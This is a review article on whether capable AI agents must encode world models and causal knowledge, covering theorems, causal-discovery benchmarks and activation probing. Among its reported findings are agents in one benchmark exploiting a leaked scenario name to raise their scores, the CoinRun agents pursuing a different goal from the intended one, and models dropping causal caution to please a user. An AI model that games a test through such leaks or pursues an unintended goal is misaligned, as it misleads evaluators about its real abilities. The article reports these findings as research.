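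The test can miss rare outcomes. If pushing the door broke the handle one time in a hundred, the chance of no breakage in 50 pushes would be 0.61. An optimal robot would then bet on "at most k" breakages for every k, just as it would if the handle were unbreakable. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this depth without knowing anything about a rare accident.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the extraction still worked. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. However, these agents already planned with an explicit world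 model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can work on imperfect agents, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model acquires one.

### When little or no model is enough

Brooks was right about agents whose goals all concern only the very next state. Such an agent can be optimal without a world model, because it only needs to know which action is best for each goal. If turning a key opens a door more often than pushing does, the agent turns the key, whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. *General agents contain world models* proves that no procedure can extract even a rough limit on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

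This looks like the claim's picture of an agent that maps each situation to a good response. The theorem concerns the goals an agent can achieve, whatever objective it was trained on. A language model that succeeded at goals of depth 101 would therefore have to encode a world model, even though pretraining scores it one token at a time.

An agent that is optimal for a single reward function falls between these extremes. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They considered an observer who treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal. With N states and m actions, there are m^N policies that assign one action to each state. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments,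 because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into one that favours another. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of m^N, which is N log₂ m bits of information. This result is the same for every reward function that isn't constant.

In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a policy that picks one action for each state takes about 46 bits to specify, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that does one job perfectly may therefore encode very little of its world. The premise that correlations are enough is safer for such specialists, like a game-playing network trained on one reward, than for foundation-model agents, which accept any goal a user can put into words.

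### Random choices and hidden states

The door-pushing robot example assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can always observe its location. Neither assumption fits a language model, which samples its outputs at random and observes only part of its surroundings. Several papers have since relaxed both assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins at least half as often as the best robot, so it achieves δ = 0.5 on these goals with no knowledge of the door. Below that limit, the guarantee still holds, but randomness weakens it. For the sticking door with 50 pushes and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error rises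 from about 0.072 to 0.124.

Cifuentes also needs only much simpler goals, each offering a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. An optimal robot prefers to bet on three openings in a row (probability 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but it prefers one failure to four openings in a row (0.240). An observer can work out from these two choices that the door opens between about 68% and 72% of the time.

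Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds in the harder case where the agent sees only partial observations, even in a world where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent can meet its commitments by wandering at random until it happens to have pushed the door 50 times. The agent uses its knowledge only to make the opening bet, and it may succeed without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

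Goyal and Yadav avoid this oddity in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* by assuming that the environment can restart, which lets an observer recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its own observations. Imperfect restarts add only a small error. A coding agent comes close to meeting the restart assumption if its developers can restore its sandbox to a saved state.

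In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must remember when it can observe only part of its environment. The paper proves selection theorems, which show that an agent that performs well on a family of tasks must have some particular internal structure. These theorems assume only low average regret across the tasks, whereas the original theorem assumed competence at every goal.

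The barometer example illustrates the result about memory. Two histories end with the same low reading, but in the second the agent has just watched someone push the needle down. The chance of a storm is 1 in the first history and 0.2 in the second. If the agent must bet on "storm" or "no storm", its best bet is "storm" in the first, which wins with probability 1, and "no storm" in the second, which wins with probability 0.8. An agent that remembers the two histories as the same has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets on a storm, its chance of winning is the best possible in the first history but 75% below the best possible in the second, an average shortfall of 37.5%. Always betting against a storm gives an average shortfall of 50%, and mixing the bets gives one in between. So any agent with an average shortfall below 37.5% on this pair must keep track of whether the reading was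 observed or imposed.

Nayebi adds that none of these theorems can show that an agent must distinguish situations its tasks never test, so the knowledge they show to be necessary depends on the agent's tasks.

### How much causal knowledge this is

Transition probabilities describe the effects of interventions, provided that the agent's choice of an action counts as setting that action from outside. Nayebi shows that the extracted model then reaches the second of Pearl's levels and, in general, no further. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The same patients might recover either way, or the drug might cure exactly those who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop the rest from recovering. Both possibilities give the same recovery rate for each action, so an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing whether a particular treated patient would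 have recovered without the drug.

Even within the second level, an agent can know the effects of its own actions without knowing the effects of other interventions. A transition function gives tomorrow's pressure and barometer reading for each action today. If the agent has no action that moves either one separately, the function does not settle whether the pressure drives the reading or the reverse. An agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which. It needs to know the direction only if someone else moves the needle, which is the situation Richens and Everitt study. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

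### Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

Read literally, the theorems cover few working agents. An agent that sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file cannot return to the earlier state. Websites and colleagues change over time. The agent sees its prompt and the output of its commands, but most of the machine is hidden from it. Richens and Everitt's theorem also requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, which nobody could test in a realistic setting. They expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

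The competence condition is the more serious obstacle, because the length of the tasks an agent completes is a poor guide to n, the depth of the goals it can achieve. With the goals used in the proof, the robot must commit itself before the first push, and a single wrong result at a required step ends the attempt. A coding agent working through a software task of several hundred steps can run the test, read the error and try again. Trial and error lets it succeed with much less foresight because, as Brooks pointed out, the environment supplies results that the agent would otherwise need a model to predict. The theorem applies most strongly where mistakes are serious or irreversible, and an agent has to be right about the consequences before it acts.

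An agent that fails the conditions may still have an accurate world model. It might miss the regret bound because it plans badly, and the extraction could then fail to recover knowledge that the agent has. Poor results on hard tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a world model.

Nayebi proposes a more practical test, in which an agent chooses between a bet on some event and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The experimenter raises the ticket's chance of winning until the agent switches to it. As in the door example, the switching point reveals the probability of the event implied by the agent's choices. The test can be repeated for one history and one event at a time, with no assumption about how the environment evolves, and Nayebi suggests using it on frontier agents in open-ended settings. It would directly measure what an agent's choices encode about the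 effects of its actions, but only for the events tested.

### The lookup table

If an agent met the conditions, its policy would determine a world model, but the agent might still seem to lack one. The hard case is a lookup table that gives an action for each situation and goal.

A fairly small table could pass the extraction test. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 values of k for each, the observer asks 100,000 questions about opening bets, and a table can store the answers. In the rows about the sticking door, 35 entries read "more" and 15 read "at most", so anyone who counts them can recover the probability 0.7. But the table only returns the stored entry for each question and never uses that probability.

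The theorem applies to the table too. As the paper states, the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model but leaves open whether the agent uses one, for example to plan. The paper adds that a capable agent's internal activations must also encode the model, since the policy is a function of them. That is correct for the network as a whole, but not necessarily for its activations during a single decision. To answer one question about the door, a network only has to produce "more" or "at most", so 0.7 need not appear anywhere in its activations at that moment.

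An agent uses the 0.7 if it stores that estimate once and consults it for every goal that involves the door, as a planner does. Changing the estimate then shifts all those decisions together in a predictable way, whereas changing one entry of the table changes only one decision. This difference can show in behaviour. If someone tells the planner that the door has been oiled and now opens nine times in ten, it can revise its choices even for goals it has never faced, while the table has no row that takes this information into account.

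If the table had a row for every possible history, including every possible piece of news, no behavioural test could distinguish it from the planner, but it would be impossible to build. In a world of 20 states and five actions where any state can follow any other, there are about 2 × 10²¹ histories of just ten steps, and each needs a row for every goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A physical agent with general competence must therefore produce its choices from something far more compact. It could, for example, store each probability once and compute from it, or use a large patchwork of rules of thumb. The theorems do not establish which of these an agent uses, so finding out requires evidence from inside the model.

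Whoever filled in the table correctly must have known the odds or used a planner that encoded them. Nobody sets a neural network's weights by hand, so if its policy encodes the transition probabilities, training extracted them from data.

People who maintain that agents only imitate can still grant that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a causal model but deny that the agent represents or uses it, as with a lookup table. This position is coherent, but it gives up most of what made the imitation claim interesting. An agent that responds correctly to every goal and every change will not fail in the way that a mere learner of correlations is supposed to fail. The disagreement is then about mechanism, and the strong form of the claim no longer predicts anything about performance.

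### What behaviour leaves open

In practice, an observer never sees an agent under every goal and every change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out what an observer can conclude from limited observations about how the agent will act in a new environment. It assumes that the agent acts as if guided by its own structural causal model, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

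The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure. The patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The paper constructs two causal models that predict exactly the same frequency for each combination of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment, but different results if the patients also took a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

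| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI guided by either model correctly gives treatment 1 to the original patients. With the second drug, an AI guided by the first model still chooses treatment 1, while one guided by the second switches to treatment 0. We can't tell which model the AI has from the original hospital's records, however many there are.

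The paper turns this into an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out at least one decision under a known intervention. The condition is easier to satisfy if the intervention creates circumstances that were already common. In the medical example, the records show only that the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and +0.8, so they rule out neither treatment. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

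The uncertainty grows if the AI is pursuing a slightly different outcome from the one its observers measure. Suppose that when the measured result is good, the AI's own criterion agrees at least 90% of the time. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −0.64. If there is no known link between the two, the records do not limit the AI's preference at all. This kind of mismatch occurred with the CoinRun agents, which ran for the end of the level when people thought they wanted the coin.

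Richens and Everitt also co-wrote this paper, and its results are compatible with their theorem. The theorem assumes the observer knows the agent's decisions under all local interventions, while the hospital's records cover only one environment. Each additional environment in which the observer knows the agent predicts the effects of its decisions can narrow the set of models the agent might have. The extraction recipe can also recover mistaken beliefs. If an agent reliably pursues its goals according to its own model of the door, the same 50-push bets reveal the probability in that model, even if that probability is wrong.

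Like the hospital's records, a high score on a fixed benchmark is compatible with several inner models, including ones that would lead to bad decisions after a change the benchmark didn't include. In the informative tests, an experimenter intervenes on something the agent has only observed, tells the agent what has changed, and checks whether its choices change in the right direction.

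## Causal discovery: tests in which agents must find out what causes what

To test whether an agent can learn causes, researchers can give it an unfamiliar system and see whether it works out what affects what. They have to invent the system, because the answer to almost any question about a real one may already be in a language model's training data.

### The causal parrot thesis

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of this worry. A person can learn that higher places are colder by measuring altitude and temperature in many places and working out which affects which, or by reading it on Wikipedia. The paper argues that language models get their causal facts only by reading. Sentences about altitude lowering temperature tend to appear near questions about altitude and temperature, so the model learns a correlation between the causal question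 and its answer, then repeats the answer like a parrot.

The formal version uses two structural causal models (SCMs). One describes part of the world. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, plausibly because wealth raises both. The other, which Zečević and colleagues call a meta SCM, describes a text that states the first model's causal graph. Anyone who reads the text can work out what would happen if a country ate more chocolate, without running the experiment. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, as in Pearl's account of what models learn from text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right exactly when the right answer also minimises its training error, which requires the fact to have been in its training text.

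Zečević and colleagues could not prove the conjecture because they could not trace the causal facts in the training data to their sources, so they tested only how well models answered causal questions. Twenty questions were about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, but Zečević and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the questions, which were already online in an earlier version of the paper.

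A model may likewise have memorised the answer to any published question. In most later tests, a program therefore generates a new causal structure for each episode, and the variable names are random strings or give no reliable clue to their roles. A correct answer then can't be a memorised fact, though it could come from a memorised method, since textbooks explain how to run a controlled experiment. But an agent that uses such a method to find an unknown cause has done more than the parrot thesis allows.

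### Two crystals and a hidden graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. Each crystal has a resonance frequency and other properties, such as radiation and temperature, and the same hidden structural causal model governs both crystals. The agent starts with a few records of earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal, the manipulator. It must then predict the resonance frequency of the other crystal, the reactor, from the reactor's other properties.

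Suppose that the hidden equations are as follows, with numbers made up for illustration:

- temperature = its own baseline + 2 × radiation
- conductivity = its own baseline + radiation
- frequency = 20 + 3 × temperature + conductivity

The agent doesn't know any of this. It raises one control at a time on the manipulator crystal and reads off the results.

| Experiment | Radiation | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
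|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 25 | 18 | 113 |
| Raise radiation by 10 | 20 | 45 | 28 | 183 |
| Then raise the temperature baseline by 10 | 20 | 55 | 28 | 213 |
| Then raise the conductivity baseline by 10 | 20 | 55 | 38 | 223 |

Radiation affects frequency only through temperature and conductivity, but after the radiation experiment alone, an agent might conclude that it acts directly, because frequency rose by 70. The next two experiments show that each unit of temperature adds 3 to the frequency and each unit of conductivity adds 1. The extra radiation had raised temperature by 20 and conductivity by 10, which accounts for the whole rise of 3 × 20 + 10 = 70. If the reactor crystal has a temperature of 70 and a conductivity of 50, its frequency must be 20 + 3 × 70 + 50 = 280.

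These interventions are weaker than the do(X=x) of causal theory. Turning up the temperature control shifts the baseline but does not stop radiation from heating the crystal. In the main test, the agent can run at most 12 experiments when there are four variables and 20 when there are six. It gets a lot of help from the prompt, which includes the information that the relationships are linear and contain no loops, and advice to learn about causes by intervening.

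At every step the agent must write down its current hypothesis, including the causal arrows, the equation for frequency and the coefficients, so Yang and colleagues can score the prediction and the mechanism separately. They score the arrows with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of the true arrows that the agent found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. An agent that named three of the nine true arrows and no false ones would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

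The most discussed results are for GPT-5.2-high (GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting) on systems of six variables.

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records, no experiments | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records, up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| No records, up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues are too harsh on the model when they read the top row as a gap between predicting well and understanding the mechanism. Every arrow the model named was correct, and it recovered the full equation for frequency, including the coefficients. It left out arrows among the other properties, which it didn't need for the prediction. Passive records often don't settle the direction of those arrows, and the prompt had told the model to be explicit about anything that remained ambiguous, so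 some of the omissions may reflect a correct refusal to guess.

The middle row is better evidence about causal discovery. With experiments, the model found most of a graph that a program had just drawn at random, so it couldn't have been repeating a memorized answer. But it predicted 90% of frequencies correctly from five records alone, and only 80% when it had the same records plus experiments. Extra evidence wouldn't make an ideal reasoner's predictions worse, so the model must have been mishandling some of what it learned. Its performance also depended on the size of the system. In the main test it recovered every three-variable graph perfectly, but with seven variables only 64% of its predictions were right.

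The weaker GPT-5-mini often stopped too soon. With four variables, it predicted 48% of frequencies correctly, and it left about half of its experiments unused whether it succeeded or failed. In the failed runs, its final hypothesis tended to contradict measurements it had already made. Yang and colleagues then added a step in which the model checked its hypothesis against its own data. This step gave the model no new information about the crystals, but accuracy rose to 60%. That is six more correct answers in 50 episodes, too few to be sure of the size of the gain.

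When GPT-5-mini was given a well-chosen series of experiments instead of choosing its own, its accuracy rose much further, to 90%, but its F1 score for the graph's arrows fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. The well-chosen experiments helped it fit the equation for frequency but weren't enough for it to work out the rest of the graph.

### Reasoning from a graph that someone else supplies

Models are better at drawing conclusions from a known causal structure than at discovering one. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) put 11 questions to more than 20 language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. Each question described two independent causes of the same effect.

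When an effect has two possible causes, people adjust their estimate of one too little after learning whether the other is present. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each occur independently on half of all days, and either one is enough to wet the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the chance of rain is 1 when the sprinkler was off and 0.5 when it was on. Psychologists call this drop "explaining away". It is 0.5 here, but it was only about 0.1 in the students' answers to comparable questions. The students also tended to let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other before they knew anything about the effect, even though the causes were independent.

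Most of the language models explained away more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent. A causal model with a few adjustable parameters also predicted most of the language models' answers well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers followed much the same pattern when Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings and added irrelevant text to the prompt. Smaller and older models were less consistent under these changes, though step-by-step reasoning made many of them more consistent.

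A model that only imitated human writing should have picked up human errors along with the facts. But the results don't show that the models did better than the students, because the questions gave no base rates and so had no uniquely correct answers. The students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes, which is sensible in real life, while most models assumed the stated causes were the only ones.

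### Choosing which experiment to run

In CausaLab, even a poorly chosen experiment gives the agent some information. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents choose experiments, testing thirteen models from five vendors over 6,727 episodes. In each episode, the agent must find the direct causes of an outcome among randomly named variables and estimate the strength of each. It pays for every observation, and more for every experiment.

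An agent in this test can hold several variables fixed at once, and it needs to do so to tell direct effects from indirect ones. In the crystal example, raising radiation alone changed the frequency by 70, even though radiation had no direct effect on it. An experimenter who also held temperature and conductivity constant would have seen no change. Liu and colleagues found that, in systems with linear effects, agents ran no such controlled experiments on smaller budgets and ran at least one in only 15% of episodes on the largest. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agents tried more variables.

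Liu and colleagues then gave a mid-tier model the results of suitable controlled experiments, and it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from poorly controlled experiments, it identified them in nine. The researchers attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify in the linear systems to the design of the experiments rather than to the reasoning afterwards. This figure probably exaggerates the contrast, because they assign each error to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and an agent that never runs the right experiment can't misinterpret its results. The trial with supplied data doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one model and 15 systems.

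The most recent models face the same difficulty in a more realistic setting. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent has about 25 controls, most of them useless or harmful, and 15 experiments to find a fix. The names and units are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. A repair counts only if it achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and the agent gives a mostly correct account of the cause.

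GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) stayed below 4%. Roughly half of Claude Opus 5.5's successful repairs came with an inadequate explanation. Most of the open-weight models tested a useful control on its own in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the working dose or combination. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it, which suggests that they had little trouble recognising a good result.

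A companion test gives the agent an explicit causal question, such as whether one variable affects another, and leaves it to collect and interpret the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 basic questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96%, although Gemini had almost never managed a repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% of the basic questions correctly. Its scores depended heavily on the harness. On the harder questions, it scored 77% in a simple loop where it could write code and 41% in a harness that split the work into planning, analysis and interpretation stages. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

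Traditional statistics can still do better than some language models at drawing causal graphs. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers arrows from independence between variables, reached an F1 of 42.7% with a simple rule for choosing interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 22.9%, about the same as random graphs (23.6%). The language models drew too many arrows. Random graphs score this well because the true graphs have so many arrows. The paper presents these numbers as a check on the benchmark rather than an evaluation of the models.

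Choosing informative actions is easier when each task stands alone. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* compared two settings. In the simpler one, an agent had to find out which features of objects earned a reward, and leading models chose their tests with nearly optimal efficiency. The harder one was Alchemy, a game with hidden causal rules. According to an earlier account of this work, *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024), these rules change at random between episodes but stay the same across the trials within an episode, so what the agent learns in early trials should help it in later ones.

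The models in Alchemy struggled to improve from trial to trial. They did improve when the researchers had them summarise their observations at regular intervals, and some then relearned the rules after an unannounced change. The summaries contained only what the models had already seen. The researchers conclude that the main challenge is combining knowledge over time, and that there is probably no intrinsic barrier to future models mastering it.

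### Data that mislead

Real investigators often have data that are skewed as well as incomplete. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 14 scenarios with skewed data. The agent designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts, aiming to make as many drones as possible survive. It may test 200 drones in up to ten batches. The researchers then try its final design on 1,000 more.

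In one family of scenarios, the agent can inspect only the drones that come back. Bad weather breaks some antennas, and a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose 80 of 100 drones with broken antennas survive, but only 50 of 100 with working antennas do. Of the 130 drones that return, 80 have broken antennas, so a designer who looks at these survivors will think that antennas need more protection. But if every antenna worked, survival would fall from 65% to 50%.

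Thirty models played the game, from GPT-OSS-120B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68.0%. Submitting the starting design unchanged gives 49%, and the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer made no consistent difference. The survival rate of agents working in a loop rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the researchers stopped selecting for survivors in the data, so that selection accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

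The agents also had to explain their designs in a report. Only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning, even though some of the others had high survival rates. The exact percentage is uncertain because other language models graded the reports and agreed only moderately about the causal criteria. The designs also suggest a lack of causal understanding. In about 10% of the sessions with the antenna trap, the agent had already tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a stronger one, which it would have had little reason to do if it understood why a weak antenna works. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in one session after a weak antenna had given 70% survival.

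The software interface exposed an internal name for each scenario, such as one containing the words "deployment zone trap", and agents that picked it up did 18.5 percentage points better on average. The researchers closed this leak before collecting their main results. Any test of causal discovery has to prevent such leaks, because they can let an agent score well without finding out what causes what.

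### Questions with no answer in the data

In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), the agent can't intervene. It reads a story about a made-up causal system, analyses a table of data and answers questions from all three of Pearl's levels. In many cases, the right conclusion is that the evidence does not settle the question.

In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Whether they irrigate also depends on an unmeasured confounder, the soil's permeability, which affects erosion too. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, but that is not enough to determine irrigation's average effect on erosion over all fields without a further assumption, such as that the effect is the same on every field. An agent should therefore decline to estimate that average. The most common reasoning error usually took the form of claiming too much from a variable like the subsidy.

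Leban and colleagues tested 12 models on a realistic exam and a harder one. They combined wrong answers and numerical errors into one score, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. GPT-6 Astra did best on the realistic exam (0.211), ahead of GLM 5.3 (0.268). On the hard exam, GLM 5.3 did best (0.559), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (0.627), and GPT-6 Astra came fourth (0.733). Astra still had the highest pass rate on the hard exam (90.4%) for questions that have either a definite answer or no answer, but its overall score was worse because it gave poor error margins for its estimates.

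All 12 models could identify the causal graph from the story almost without error, but they differed in how well they judged what follows from it. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

Models' caution about causal claims also depends on what the user seems to want. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models pointed this out in 91.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When a manager wanted practical advice about the same figures, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3% of cases. After Okumura added a one-sentence instruction to reconsider the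 judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, caution returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

Okumura concludes that the models have the ability but suppress it to be helpful. The large difference between the two prompts supports this, since the figures were identical in both. The recovery is weaker evidence because caution was the right response in all six scenarios. A model that added standard warnings whenever someone mentioned causation would have recovered just as well. Scenarios in which the data justified a causal conclusion would have shown whether the models could tell the difference.

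### A missing ability or an unreliable one?

These failures have two possible explanations. Language models may lack the ability to discover causes and succeed only on tests that don't require it, or they may have the ability but often fail to use it.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make the strongest case that LLMs lack the ability to discover causal structure. They point out that models fine-tuned to infer causal graphs from descriptions of correlations score well, but their scores collapse when the variables are renamed. They also prove that if a model's representations of two candidate answers differ by only a small amount δ, the scores it gives them differ by at most a constant times √δ. In large systems, the descriptions of rival causal graphs are nearly identical, so δ approaches zero and the model can't reliably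 score the right graph higher.

The proof covers only models whose internal representations barely change during training, or that behave as if they did. Roy and Parbhoo treat fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt as such cases, but this is an idealisation, and large models do form new representations as they train. The main example is also unfair. It contrasts a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, with a fork, in which B causes both A and C. Both graphs imply that A and C are correlated and become independent once B is held fixed, so no person or statistical method could tell which graph is right from those facts alone. The proposed remedy even relies on a language model to predict what would change under a given intervention, while a separate program tracks which graphs remain possible, so it could not work if the model had no causal competence.

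The argument that the models can discover causes, but only unreliably, is that they sometimes need little help to do better. GPT-5-mini improved when it checked its hypothesis against its own data, and the agents in Alchemy improved when they summarised what they had seen. Neither step gave them any new information about the causal structure, so a model that wholly lacked the ability would have gained nothing from either.

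More specific help is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues wrote a five-step procedure that got three models to run controlled experiments, which these models had never done on their own. But an agent can follow such a procedure without understanding why it works, and the three models still did worse than stronger models. Knowing that a comparison needs controls is a large part of causal competence, and an agent that never thinks to collect controlled data lacks that part, even if it interprets such data correctly.

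The gap is also narrower in newer models. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the ACED systems in which two controls had to work together, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 3%. Both use the same general approach, so that approach doesn't rule out such repairs. Even newer models have already come out, so these scores will probably soon be out of date.

All the models in ACED still failed often when two independent causes each explained part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra found a full repair in one of 18 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Astra can combine two fixes, since it succeeded with paired controls. It may keep looking in that task because neither control does much alone, but stop after fixing one of two independent causes because it sees an improvement. If so, this would be the same premature stopping that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-5-mini. Requiring the agent to check for any remaining loss before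 answering should then raise its score. If it didn't, there would be a stronger case that the agent lacks an ability.

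## Representation and use: what is found inside models when they act

When an agent fails, its behaviour often can't show whether it lacked the knowledge it needed or had the knowledge and didn't use it. Success can be ambiguous too, because the theorems about capable agents don't establish whether the agents use the world model encoded in their choices. Researchers therefore also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into an output.

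### Probes and activation interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given fact from one of these lists. For example, to test whether a model keeps track of whether a door in a story is open, a researcher would run the model on many stories, save its activations at one layer, and label each set by whether the door was open at that point. The researcher would train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

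A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations, but the probe may have worked it out itself. If a story mentions that Anna shut the door and the activations merely preserve those words, a powerful probe can still infer that the door is shut. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews earlier work on this problem, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input.

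In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang check a probe by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its success would reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes with the usual settings had very low selectivity.

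Researchers can also compare a probe with a predictor that uses only the prompt. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent was about to ask the user a question or act. The probes scored about 1.0, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the prompt-only predictor scored 0.93 to 0.99 with Qwen models, so the probes added little to what could be predicted from the prompt.

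Even information that a model has worked out for itself may have no effect on what it does. Researchers can test for an effect with an activation intervention, in which they change the activations partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as predicted. A probe alone establishes only what Pearl calls an association. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used both methods on models that judged factual statements truthfully or deceptively, and concluded that many of the features a probe relied on reflected the behaviour but did not cause it.

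A failed intervention proves less than a successful one, because the researcher may have changed the wrong thing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict fairly well how settled an agent was on its next action, but edits at the same place in the network did not reliably produce the intended action. According to the paper, this does not show that the information there is irrelevant. The edits covered only some layers and directions, and no edit was known to work on this model, so there was nothing to check the method against.

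### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that a network can build and use a model of its world comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly played Othello games. The model saw only the names of squares, such as F4, never the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. The researchers then removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and trained the model again. The error rate on all games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games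 can't explain the model's accuracy.

The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Probes trained on an untrained network misclassified about 26%, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

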